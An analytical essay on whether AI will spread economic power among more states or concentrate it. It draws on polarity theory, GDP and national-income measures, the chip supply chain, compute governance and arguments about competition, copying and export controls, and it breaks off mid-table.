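# Will AI spread economic power among more states or strengthen those already ahead?

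## Poles, economic power and the AI supply chain

Political scientists call the states in the top rank of the international order poles, and the number of poles is the order's polarity. An order with one pole is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar. The Cold War order was bipolar, with the United States and the Soviet Union well above everyone else. The order that followed the Soviet collapse of 1991 is usually called unipolar, with the United States alone at the top.

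Artificial intelligence (AI) could change the number of poles, but researchers disagree about whether that number would rise or fall. AI moves economic activity between countries, so it might shrink the lead of the states now on top. It also depends on specialised chips that a handful of companies make, so it might strengthen the states with authority over those companies. Researchers disagree partly because they define "power" and "economic weight" differently.

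### How many poles there are now

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the idea of polarity its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). The number of poles, or great powers, affects how states protect themselves. Where there are two or more, scholars in this tradition expect each to balance against the others, arming or recruiting allies to hold a rival in check. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz wrote that significant changes follow when the number of great powers falls to two or one.

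Scholars do not agree on how many poles there are today. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Brooks and Wohlforth conceded that the United States had become less dominant over twenty years but placed it safely above China and far above everyone else. They wrote that the world "is neither bipolar nor multipolar". In their answer to critics, *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023), they made the slightly more modest claim that the system is closer to unipolarity than to the alternatives, if polarity means the distribution of the resources that states can use to pursue their aims.

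Joshua Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment*, a collection of replies, objected that poles have never had to be equals. Historians count Austria-Hungary and the Soviet Union as poles, though both were much weaker than the strongest state of their day, because other leading states had to take them into account in peace and war. Brooks and Wohlforth see little balancing and infer that there is one pole. Shifrinson replied that whether states balance matters more than how intensely they do it, and that the United States would hardly be courting India and Japan against China if it had no peer to worry about.

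Other writers count two poles, or several unequal ones. In *It Is a Bipolar World Whether Folks Like It or Not*, Daniel Drezner names the United States and China as the two poles. He treats the growth of BRICS (a grouping that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) as a sign that its members want multipolarity, not that they have it. The Quincy Institute's *America Is Too Scared of the Multipolar World* (2023) argues that the future is either bipolar or a lopsided multipolarity with the United States as the strongest power.

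Much of this dispute is about how strong a state must be to count as a great power, as Brooks and Wohlforth themselves noted in an earlier article, *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century* (2016). Nuno Monteiro defines a great power by its ability to fight sustained campaigns unaided outside its own region. On that definition, China's economy could grow to ten times the size of America's and the world would stay unipolar if China chose not to build a military to match. John Mearsheimer requires only that a state be able to put up a serious fight against the leading state, and on that definition the world has been multipolar since 1991.

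They concluded that polarity is too coarse a measure to track change, and proposed sorting states into superpowers, great powers that might become superpowers, and other great powers. In 2016 they put the United States alone in the top group and China alone in the middle one. These categories are useful for studying AI because a state could gain a lot of power from it without becoming a pole.

A workable definition of a pole is a state, or a bloc able to act as one, whose total resources put it in the top rank. This excludes states that are strong in only one area. Bilahari Kausikan, a former Singaporean diplomat writing in the same collection as Shifrinson, thinks control of a critical resource now counts for as much as armies or output, and that this makes the world multipolar. He seems right that such control gives a state leverage, but it is better to distinguish having leverage from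 being a pole. The Netherlands has influence because it is home to the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, but it is not a pole.

### What a share of world output leaves out

The most common shortcut for counting poles is to compare gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. Students of great-power politics have traditionally treated GDP as the best proxy for power, according to the ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of Michael Beckley's book. Using GDP can by itself change the count. In a collection of replies to Brooks and Wohlforth, Anne-Marie Slaughter pointed out that their critics need only add the European Union to the table. The International Monetary Fund put American GDP at $26.9 trillion, China's at $19.4 trillion and the EU's at $17.8 trillion, with Japan and India each between $3 trillion and $5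 trillion. She called the top three an order of magnitude ahead of the rest, but on her own figures the gap is more like four to six times, which is still large. Her case is weaker on whether the EU can use those resources as a single state would, since she grants that its members remain sovereign.

Beckley (2018), in *Stop Obsessing About China*, notes that nineteenth-century Russia had Europe's largest GDP and military but still lost repeatedly to Britain, France and Germany. He argues that gross output ignores what a state must spend to feed, police and protect its own people, and so makes poor, populous countries look stronger than they are.

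GDP also omits the things that turn output into influence:

- Military strength builds up over decades. In 2014, by the figures that Brooks and Wohlforth collected, the United States had 22.5% of world GDP but 34% of world military spending, and spending in any one year understates a stock of ships, aircraft and bases that took far longer to acquire.
- Control of technology shows up poorly. The United States then earned about $105 billion a year from royalties and licence fees, and China earned less than $1 billion.
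- Financial reach, such as the ability to impose sanctions or to own companies abroad, is mostly absent.

These figures are more than ten years old, so they show how far the measures can diverge but do not describe the present balance. The omissions do not all favour Washington. Kausikan cites Chinese official statistics that put China's share of world manufacturing output at about 30% in 2021, well above its share of GDP, and factories matter in a long war. Even the GDP share depends on the prices used. The 2016 article gives China's share for 2014 as 11.3% in a series that strips out price changes and 13.4% in another at current prices.

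### How shares move

Suppose a country produces 25 of the world's 100 units of output and grows 5% a year while the rest of the world grows 3%. After 20 years, the country's output has grown to 25 × 1.05²⁰, or about 66, and the rest of the world's to 75 × 1.03²⁰, or about 135. The country's share has risen from 25% to roughly 33%. If the growth rates were swapped, its share would fall to between 18% and 19%.

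The rest of the world's economy grows by about 80% in this example even as its share of output falls, so a falling share is compatible with rising prosperity. Modest differences in growth also change shares slowly. If the country grew two points a year faster than the rest of the world, it would need about 57 years to reach half of world output. If it grew at 10% and the rest of the world at 3%, it would pass half in under 20 years. The effect of AI on polarity therefore depends heavily on whether it adds a fraction of a point to growth or several points, and on whether the gain lasts.

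For scale, China's share rose from 4.5% in 2000 to 11.3% in 2014, which implies growth about 7% a year faster than the rest of the world over that period.

### GDP and national income

GDP counts what a country produces inside its borders, including in foreign-owned factories, while national income counts what its residents receive from production at home and abroad. The two are close for most large countries, which is why people use them interchangeably, but AI could widen the gap.

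Suppose a data centre adds $1 billion a year to its host country's output, of which $200 million goes to local workers, landlords and the tax office and $800 million is profit for a foreign owner. The host's GDP rises by $1 billion, but its national income rises by only $200 million. The other $800 million counts as national income for the owner's country, whose GDP does not change. A map of AI activity could therefore show it spreading to more states while most of the income goes to those already ahead.

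Something similar happened in manufacturing. Brooks and Wohlforth cite research finding that each iPhone or iPad added $229 to $275 to the American trade deficit with China, although Chinese workers received $10 or less of that in direct wages. This example applies only to trade statistics, because GDP already subtracts imported parts. Ownership is better evidence. In 2010 foreign companies controlled 84% of the exports that China assembled from imported components, and their profits on that work counted in China's GDP but in other countries' national income.

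GDP and national income suit different purposes. A government can tax, regulate or seize what is on its territory, so GDP gives some indication of the resources within its reach. National income is the better guide to what a country's residents can save, invest or spend on research.

### The layers of the AI supply chain

AI developers speak of compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. Training is the process by which a system learns from data; running the finished system, which specialists call inference, also takes large amounts of compute. The chain from machine tools to finished product has seven main layers:

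1. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers.
2. Chip design fixes the layout of the processors that do AI's arithmetic; Nvidia is the best-known designer.
3. Fabrication plants, above all those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, turn the designs into working chips.
4. Memory chips sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy.
5. Data centres house, connect and cool thousands of chips, and power plants and grids keep them running.
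6. Models are the trained systems themselves, which developers build by running data through all this hardware.
7. Applications put a model to work for a user, for instance as a coding assistant or a customer-service agent.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, adds advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit, and the refined minerals that go into chips and electrical equipment. He argues that the chain matters for power because whoever controls an input that nobody else can supply controls the output that needs it. By his measurements, suppliers are fewest in the layers furthest from the user, where the public pays least attention.

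### Why governments can control compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked which ingredient of AI a government could realistically control. They rated compute, data, algorithms (the methods that turn data into a model) and skilled people on four properties, using their own judgement rather than measurements.

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
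|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute is detectable because it takes up a lot of space and uses a lot of power. In 2023, Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can find such buildings, although an owner might hide one underground or inside another industrial site. A photograph of the roof also doesn't show whether the machines inside are doing AI work.

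Computing power is excludable because chips are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to sell it or rent it out, or can unplug it, and two users cannot use the same processing capacity at once. Anyone can use a published algorithm, and many people can use it at the same time. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

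Officials can measure compute by counting chips and checking their published speed and memory, but there is no comparable unit for a research team's talent. Few suppliers make the chips, and new ones cannot appear quickly because the most advanced lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

These properties matter because compute is a major ingredient of AI. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months from 2010 to early 2023, while computing performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers covered the difference by spending more, which favours rich companies and rich countries.

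The bottom row of the table shows the limit of this kind of control. A finished model is a file that thieves can copy or its developer can publish, and running a single copy takes far less hardware than training the model did. Controls on chips therefore mainly affect who can build the best systems and who can serve them to millions of users, and have much less effect on who can use an existing one. The four properties also do not determine who benefits from the control. The same paper lists spreading AI development across countries among the possible uses of compute policy, and the centralisation of power among its risks.

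### Three possible outcomes

AI could create a world with several poles if countries outside today's top rank gained enough output, income and technical capacity from it to roughly match the United States and China, or at least to meet Shifrinson's lower threshold. Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope that strength in one part of the supply chain, together with wide use of AI in their own economies, will bring about a multipolar AI world. That would still fall short of a multipolar order if military and financial power stayed where they are.

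AI could instead strengthen those already ahead, either the United States alone or the United States and China, while other countries grow richer and more dependent on them. Segal considers the AI world already bipolar. He counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe.

The remaining possibility is that one state pulls far ahead of all the others, including China or the United States. This could happen if advanced AI systems speed up the development of their successors, so that an early lead widens by itself. Segal suggests that this kind of self-improvement might keep middle powers from ever catching up, and the same could be true of whichever of the two leaders came second. Some scholars call an order "unipolar" only if one power holds more than half of the system's capabilities. Brooks and Wohlforth observed in 2016 that no state had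 ever done so, but a state with this kind of lead might be the first.

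## The case that AI spreads economic activity and weakens dominant states

One answer to the question of how many poles AI will leave is that there will be more of them, because AI will move economic activity out of the states that lead now. The argument has five steps:

1. AI makes cognitive work cheap, and the rich countries' advantage rests largely on such work.
2. The things that stay scarce, such as factories, energy, minerals and manual labour, lie all over the world.
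3. Rival AI companies compete for customers, so the buyers of AI keep much of the gain.
4. Countries that are behind can copy new technology faster than the leaders can invent it.
5. States with their own capital, or with an input that others need, can play the large powers off against each other.

Writers who defend one of these steps may not accept the others. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives the fullest account of why physical inputs, competition and copying would spread production, but he offers it as an objection to his own argument that the country leading in AI could outgrow everyone else.

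The steps also threaten different incumbents. Cheap cognitive work would hurt the rich countries as a group, competition between AI companies limits what the United States can earn from its lead, and playing the two powers off against each other limits both Washington and Beijing. A change that weakens the rich countries might strengthen China, so the steps do not necessarily lead to a multipolar world.

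### Cheap cognitive work

In *The Great AI Inversion*, ericraza, a blogger from Madagascar, writes, "For decades, the West rented the South's cheap labor." He hopes poor countries can now rent cheap cognition through AI. A hospital or ministry that could never afford enough specialists might buy something close to their work by the hour.

*What will AI do to global inequality*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models a similar idea using the Heckscher-Ohlin trade framework, in which countries export goods that make heavy use of the resources they have in abundance. The North has many skilled (formally educated) workers and the South has few. Because the two regions trade freely, skilled workers earn the same in both, as do unskilled workers. The North is richer only because more of its people hold the better-paid jobs. The model then adds AI that can replace skilled workers without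 limit. This makes skilled labour abundant, so skilled wages fall relative to unskilled wages, and the North loses most because it has more skilled workers.

Suppose half of Northern workers and a tenth of Southern workers are skilled, and skilled workers earn three times the unskilled wage. If the unskilled wage is 1, the average wage is 2.0 in the North and 1.2 in the South, so Northern workers earn 67% more on average. If AI halves the skilled wage to 1.5, the averages become 1.25 and 1.05, and the difference falls to 19%.

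The post acknowledges that the model leaves a lot out. Skills explain only about half of the income differences between countries, and wages for the same work differ greatly across borders. If AI makes skilled workers more productive instead of replacing them, the result reverses. Even in the model, the two regions' wages converge but their total incomes diverge, because the North owns most of the AI.

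There is some evidence that rich countries are more exposed to automation by AI. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), generative AI puts 14.2% of jobs at risk of automation in high-income countries and 4.5% in developing ones. But a country with more exposed workers won't necessarily lose output. A London law firm that automates its research still sells legal advice, and may sell more of it. Cheap cognitive work would reduce rich countries' share of the world economy only if its price fell so far that they could buy fewer imported goods with what they earn from software and advice.

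The IMF's *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that AI will spread economic activity. AI helps weaker workers most when workers differ mainly in how well they predict, but when they differ in judgement it helps the stronger ones, who are better at spotting which of its suggestions are worth following. If the second effect dominates, high-value work could concentrate further in places such as the American innovation hubs, and inequality between countries would deepen. The best reply is that judgement stays scarce only while AI lacks it, but this depends on AI improving a good deal further, and it doesn't help poorer countries that sell cognitive work themselves. Ericraza's own list of losses begins with call centres and back offices, which for thirty years gave such countries a way to grow richer.

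### The inputs that stay scarce

When one input to production becomes plentiful, the others become relatively scarce and their owners can charge more for them. *How AI Will Make Land More Valuable* (Advisor Perspectives, 2023), a syndicated column, predicts that abundant intelligence will raise the value of land, because people will want to undertake many more projects and each needs a site. Another column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2023) extends the reasoning to electricity and suggests that countries with cheap power, perhaps Spain and Morocco with solar or South Korea with nuclear, could become major exporters of AI services, even if the underlying systems came from the United States.

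Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Davidson, 2025) makes the broadest version of this case. Davidson assumes the United States is first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. It would then have a vast supply of cognitive labour, which is of little use without physical labour, machines and materials to direct. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so he expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside it too. He thinks this pattern would then sustain itself, because if factories around the world make the first robots able to build more robots, the next generation will start out just as widely spread.

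Three kinds of objection bear on this, and each concerns a different input:

- *Labour and raw materials.* Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, expect AI to reduce the returns to exactly the things that developing countries have in abundance. They think that this, with the winner-takes-all character of information technology, could undo decades of progress against poverty.
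- *Cheap factory work.* United Nations University's *Algorithm Divide* describes automated plants that let companies produce near their customers, so that Bangladesh and Vietnam lose the advantage of low wages.
- *Data and other supporting inputs.* danbjork, in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, argues that the inputs which make advanced AI useful, data among them, are scarcer in many poorer countries than in rich ones.

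The disagreement with Korinek and Stiglitz is largely about timing. AI seems likely to affect office work before physical work. Manual labour gains value in the interval, then loses it again once robots are cheap. Davidson answers that someone has to build the robots, and many countries already have factories that can do so. I think this argument holds up reasonably well for Germany, Japan, South Korea and above all China. It is much weaker for Madagascar, which has few such factories, and danbjork's objection fully applies there. The claim that scarce inputs are spread across the world is therefore a better prediction for industrial states than for poor ones.

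### Competition between sellers

Davidson gives the example of a German factory where American AI systems instruct workers on how to use their existing machines to build better products, such as robots. The manufacturing takes place in Germany, but how the gain is divided depends on how many companies offer the AI service. A single seller could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gain. If several compete, Davidson thinks the German companies might capture most of it.

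If the instructions let the factory earn an extra €100 million a year and the computing costs the seller €10 million, a lone seller could charge almost €100 million. Several sellers with equally good systems would undercut one another until the price fell close to €10 million, leaving about €90 million in Germany.

The Effective Altruism Forum post's pessimistic result for the South also depends on an assumption, that the owners of AI earn large profits. A footnote adds that with unlimited supply and a working market, the price of artificial skilled labour would fall to roughly the cost of the electricity, and the surplus would go to users instead of owners. The post calls its assumption of lasting profits a fair one. Under fierce competition, the same model would produce a much more equal world.

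Fierce competition may not last, though. Prices close to running costs never repay what companies spent on training, so some sellers would merge or drop out, and the survivors could raise their prices. Supporters of the thesis can reply that open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, limit how far prices can rise. A customer who finds the leading American system too expensive can run an open-weight model on rented hardware. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) notes that Chinese developers often give such models away, and Davidson adds that an American ban on foreign sales would risk handing the business to Chinese companies. How much open-weight models limit prices depends on how close they are to the best models.

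### Copying

Davidson thinks the strongest objection to his own case is that the leader has to do the hard work of discovery, while those behind can steal or imitate the result. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed.

He gives several reasons why AI would be hard to keep secret:

- The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on training techniques that American companies had developed.
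- When OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, it published a graph of performance against computing used, which he thinks made such systems much easier to reproduce.
- A company that sells access to its model also lets rivals collect the model's answers and train their own systems on them.
- Buyers can take physical products such as chips and robots apart.

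A government could try to block all this, but only by stopping its own companies from making profitable sales. That would make the country poorer in the short run for the sake of a larger share of the world economy later. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this, and thinks shutting out other democracies would offend many Americans. He can imagine such a policy under a small group that had seized power, or a milder version if the United States and its allies extended their existing chip controls against authoritarian countries.

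Copying takes time, and the faster the leader grows, the further a given delay leaves a follower behind. A follower who is always three years behind produces about 6% less than the leader if the leader grows 2% a year, and less than half as much if the leader grows 30% a year. So the copying argument is strong if AI adds modestly to growth and much weaker if AI makes growth explosive. Davidson does not settle the question and calls the speed of diffusion after AGI his greatest uncertainty.

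### Playing the large powers off

Bilal Baloch, writing for the Atlantic Council (2026), compares the Gulf states' approach to AI with India's refusal under Jawaharlal Nehru to side with either superpower during the Cold War. The Gulf states buy from both American AI companies and Chinese hardware suppliers, which Baloch considers strategic and Washington considers opportunistic. He describes a world "bipolar at its center", where the United States and China set the frontier, and "multipolar at its edges", where everyone else negotiates.

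Money is the Gulf's main asset, and its sovereign wealth funds can spend it without any foreign government's permission. They put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. Arabic is another asset. More than 400 million people speak it natively, but it makes up about 0.6% of the training data in the leading language models, which leaves a large market for a local developer.

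Baloch concedes that the chips and frontier models this money buys still come from the United States and China, which is the main weakness of the argument. By his account, the American government imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, and Anthropic then disabled its two most capable models worldwide. Capital helps a state negotiate, but it does not let the state keep a system running after the supplier's government objects. Baloch is also a partner at an Abu Dhabi venture capital fund, so he has a professional interest in the Gulf's prospects.

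States have more bargaining power when they supply an input that nobody else can. Besides Taiwan's chip plants and the Dutch lithography machines, the CFR article cites Japan's production of about 90% of certain chemicals that chipmakers need. It argues that no country, including the United States and China, can win economically from AI on its own.

Countries can work with both the United States and China on AI only while both powers allow it. The CFR article predicts that Washington and Beijing will each press India to commit to their AI platforms. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) offers some evidence on how many countries stand between the two, by comparing actual research collaboration and citation with what would appear if countries chose partners at random. Several European countries and other advanced economies have close ties to both American and Chinese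 research, which may give them an advantage. A broad group of countries at different levels of development is moving towards China alone. Research ties are only a rough guide to political alignment, but they suggest that it is mainly states that are already rich that can work with both powers.

### Who predicts a multipolar order and who hopes for one

Katja Bego of the British think tank Chatham House makes the most developed prediction. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026), she argues that a multipolar AI industry may emerge from four trends: a boom in military and dual-use AI (products with both civilian and military uses), closer ties between technology companies and their governments, the pursuit of national control over AI, and fear of a bubble in AI company valuations.

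Defence budgets could give young companies in smaller countries a customer and a reason to grow, as Cold War contracts did in Silicon Valley. A fall in AI companies' valuations could push buyers from expensive frontier models to cheap ones that are good enough. That would favour smaller countries, which are better placed to compete in using AI than in building it.

The defence argument looks weak so far because the sums are small. By one estimate that Bego cites, venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025. The large American cloud companies spent over $300 billion on AI infrastructure that year. Bego calls her conclusions speculative, looks only a short way ahead, assumes fairly steady technical progress and leaves AGI out. Her forecast covers only a world without a runaway leader, so it doesn't contradict Davidson's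 worry about one. It also concerns the AI market, which can have many sellers even if the world has only one or two dominant states.

Alex Pentland of Stanford makes a more sweeping claim in Stanford HAI's *A New Economic World Order May Be Based on Sovereign AI* (2026), suggesting that alliances of midsized countries could form the basis of a new order. His main example is the free trade agreement between the EU and India, which moved forward in January 2026 after 17 years and covers nearly a quarter of world GDP. He expects such countries to share digital infrastructure and to run AI agents for their own trade, banking and public services instead of relying on the big American models. India already offers other countries tools for identity, payments and documents that they can adapt. Pentland draws partly on private conversations with political leaders, who tell him that they have lost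 control of their digital systems, finances and defence. These conversations are good evidence of how those leaders feel, but the trade agreement is weaker evidence of a new centre of power, since its members keep separate armies, budgets and foreign policies.

Governments mostly express a hope that AI will spread economic power. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has called for an alliance of midsized countries that can compete with the United States and China. Segal reports similar hopes among the middle powers and wonders whether they are more than "a pipe dream". Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends "sovereign AI" strategies, which let a country shape and deploy AI in its own interest. It recommends these as a way to cope with dominance, which is different from forecasting that dominance will end. Governments' hopes still have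 some predictive value, because the trends Bego describes depend partly on what governments want. If enough of them pay for local suppliers, there will be more local suppliers.

That effort is in tension with the argument about competition. Buyers keep most of the gain only if they are free to choose the best and cheapest system, whoever makes it. A government that insists on domestic AI gives up some of that gain in return for security. In its closing chapter on the multipolar AI market, Chatham House warns that companies may have to do without the most advanced tools, and that some countries could stay on less capable technology permanently. Independence could then slow the growth that was supposed to make these countries more powerful.

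### From moved output to moved power

Even if all five steps hold and much production leaves the dominant states, several more things must be true before the international order becomes multipolar.

This case depends on income staying in the countries where production moves. Davidson asks whether American companies could take most of the surplus from factories abroad and, over time, buy up most of the world's physical capital. If they did, Germany's GDP would boom, but much of the new income would go to American shareholders. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) predicts that AI will shift revenue from domestic economies to the countries where AI is built. The Effective Altruism Forum post adds that the rent and electricity payments a country earns by hosting a data centre barely change as the AI becomes more valuable.

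For economic power to spread, control has to move too. A German factory that takes its instructions from an American model needs the continued permission of the American company and its government. The reply is that the dependence is mutual. The factory's foreign owner relies on German courts to enforce its ownership, Germany can tax the profits, and the AI company loses a customer if it cuts off the service. How much this protects Germany depends on which side could replace the other sooner. A published model already running on German servers would protect it far better than a contract with the American company.

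For new poles to emerge, the gains also have to go to a few states. If the American share of world output is 25%, then China's is about 18% and India's is under 5%, on the IMF figures that Slaughter used. If the United States lost five points and they were spread evenly over a hundred countries, each would gain a twentieth of a point and no new pole would appear. If India gained all five, it would at least double its share but still have less than half of America's. If China gained them, it would overtake the United States, and the world would look more bipolar or might acquire a new leader. This is a serious possibility because China has a large share of world manufacturing, and under the scarcity argument the countries that already have factories gain.

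Finally, states have to turn their new output into other kinds of power, including military strength, which takes decades to build. A leading state whose share of a growing world economy falls could end up better armed than before, with allies who can pay for more of their own defence.

Supporters of the thesis can make a more modest claim, that the dominant states would lose leverage even if no new major power emerged. The Chatham House chapter argues that a market with more suppliers would reduce the power of two countries and a few companies over the technology, and make it harder for them to coerce countries that depend on them. This claim requires far less, because buyers need only a tolerable alternative, which they can have even if no one matches the United States or China in total resources.

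## The case that AI strengthens the states already ahead

The opposite view is that AI will mostly reward the states that lead today, through four mechanisms that reinforce one another. The best models cost so much that few companies can build them, and revenue from those models pays for the next ones. The governments with authority over these companies can cut other countries off. Countries that adopt AI early also grow faster than those that adopt it late.

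High costs, reinvested revenue and legal authority mainly favour the United States, and to a lesser extent China, because the leading companies are there. Early adoption would favour rich countries as a group.

### Few companies can afford the best models

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks) into three parts. Training the model is a large fixed cost. Adapting it to one use, such as working with a hospital's records, is a much smaller one. Running it is cheap. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for about 100,000 syllables of generated text, which was probably close to its running cost.

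A seller with more customers can spread its fixed costs further. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, which is $130 per customer with a million customers and $1.30 with a hundred million. The same model can also edit prose, plan holidays and check code, so its developer can enter a new industry without paying for the training again.

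The main inputs to AI also favour companies that are already large. Leading developers have increased their spending on compute about 3.1-fold a year for fifteen years. Google and Meta can train on data from their own platforms, while outsiders face growing restrictions on collecting data. One survey cited by Korinek and Vipra found that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Skilled researchers prefer to work where the computers and other good researchers are, so a new company has to pay extra to hire them.

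If spending kept growing at that rate, the successor to a model that cost $130 million in 2023 would cost about $350 billion in 2030. Korinek and Vipra doubt that this can go on indefinitely, since no sector can outgrow the whole economy for ever. But in the meantime, rising costs limit how many developers can survive. If customers pay $10 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and a competitive model costs $1 billion a year to develop, the market can support ten developers. If the development cost triples and the market stays the same size, it can support only three. Korinek and Vipra call this a growing force towards natural monopoly, but they can't say whether costs or revenues will rise faster.

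Some think AI could develop as digital platforms did in the early 2000s, when years of losses drove most companies out and left the survivors with monopoly profits.

So far there is little sign of this with models. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models better than the original GPT-4. On a leaderboard where users pick the better of two answers, the top model beat the fourth-placed one only 57.7% of the time. Elon Musk's company xAI reached the top three 17 months after its founding.

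More recent figures also show a competitive market. In an August 2026 paper, Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal sellers score 1,000. American competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated above 1,800. The use of frontier models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, while advanced chip packaging scores 8,100.

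For the balance of power among states, though, the companies' location matters more than their number. The top four developers on the 2024 leaderboard were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. All four are American, although DeepMind began in Britain and still has a large presence there. Competition between them may lower prices for foreign customers, but it doesn't reduce the American government's authority over them.

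### Revenue, compute and better models

A developer with more revenue can buy more compute and train a better model, which attracts more customers and brings in more revenue. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which investment also makes models cheaper to use. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were each more than tripling their AI revenue annually in late 2024.

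Up to that point, investors had paid for much of the loop. Korinek and Vipra report that many observers thought prices in 2024 barely covered running costs. Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI. This reliance on investors favors countries with deep capital markets, and American start-ups receive about 75% of the reported venture funding for generative AI. But money from elsewhere works just as well, and Korinek and Vipra take xAI's rise as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough can compete.

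Newcomers with money would have more trouble if AI also speeds up AI research, which Korinek and Vipra call an "intelligence feedback loop". A company whose unreleased model is better at programming than its rivals' models will build its next model faster, so its lead will grow, provided that further progress doesn't become difficult too quickly. In 2024 Google announced that AI was generating more than a quarter of its new code. If a model could improve itself without human help, Korinek and Vipra think the first company to have one might end up with a large monopoly.

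The same could happen between countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrate this with a toy example in which two economies follow the same growth path, with country A one period ahead of country B. Under ordinary exponential growth, in which an economy's size at time *t* is e^t, A is always e^(t+1) / e^t = e times as large as B, or about 2.7 times. Now suppose that the growth rate itself keeps rising, so that the size is e^(t²). The ratio becomes:

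e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

This is about 20 when *t* is 1 and about 150 when *t* is 2. B is still only one period behind, but its economy has become tiny compared with A's. The example assumes that B never copies anything from A and that no shortage of land, energy or anything else limits growth. RAND, an American research institute, has modelled this kind of feedback in more detail and uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that the rival can no longer close.

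### Legal authority over the suppliers

A state can control who buys from a company without owning it. According to Akimitsu's summary, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that a state with jurisdiction over the central points of a global network can deny its adversaries access and gather information from whatever passes through. American law covers many of these points in AI, including the main chip designers, the largest cloud companies and about three-quarters of the computing capacity that Epoch AI had counted by May 2025. The American controls that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 suggest that this authority extends to finished models as well as chips.

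The economist Albert Hirschman described in 1945 how a large state can draw smaller partners into trade and then exploit their dependence on that trade. On this reasoning, a government that wants power over other countries should begin by selling them AI. The Trump administration says it is pursuing "global dominance through technology exports", which fits his account well.

Threatening to withhold an input is usually more powerful than threatening to charge more for it, because most critical inputs are a small part of the final product's cost. If a material accounts for 1% of the cost of a chip, tripling its price makes the chip only 2% more expensive, but a manufacturer without the material can't make the chip.

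This mechanism favours China as well as the United States. China produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, and Akimitsu gives gallium production a concentration score of nearly 9,800. But cutting off a country's access gives that country, and others that see it happen, a reason to look for a different supplier.

### Adopting early

The argument from early adoption is based on an analogy with the Great Divergence, when countries that industrialised in the nineteenth century grew much richer than the rest of the world. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) fear that AI will create inequality faster and more pervasively than industrialisation did. They write from the perspective of countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have long been economically marginalised.

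Okolo and Raji describe a cycle in which the countries that invest most in AI also attract the best researchers and write the technical standards and rules, which strengthens their position. Poorer countries then have to use systems trained mostly on Western data. Many people there can't use AI, since only 27% of the population of low-income countries is online. Okolo and Raji do see some movement in the other direction, such as India's growing AI capabilities and the African Union's AI strategy.

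The Council of Economic Advisers reports that low-income economies accounted for less than 1% of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, while middle-income economies accounted for half, more than their share of world output. These figures support the idea that AI will leave the poorest countries behind, but they don't show rich countries pulling away from middle-income countries such as Brazil or India.

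The effect also depends on which workers AI replaces. The Council cites a study by Alonso and colleagues estimating that AI could eventually raise American GDP by 4.7% to 19.5%. The high figure applies if AI mainly replaces unskilled labour, in which case rich and poor countries diverge. The Heckscher-Ohlin model on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the opposite result because it assumes AI replaces skilled workers, which is closer to what current systems do.

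### The White House's "second Great Divergence"

The Council's January 2026 report examines whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence if it turns out to be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. The Council considers the future too uncertain to give a direct answer, so it compares countries on investment, performance and adoption. It finds that the United States generally ranks first, China second and the EU third.

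| Indicator | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $109 billion | China: $9 billion |
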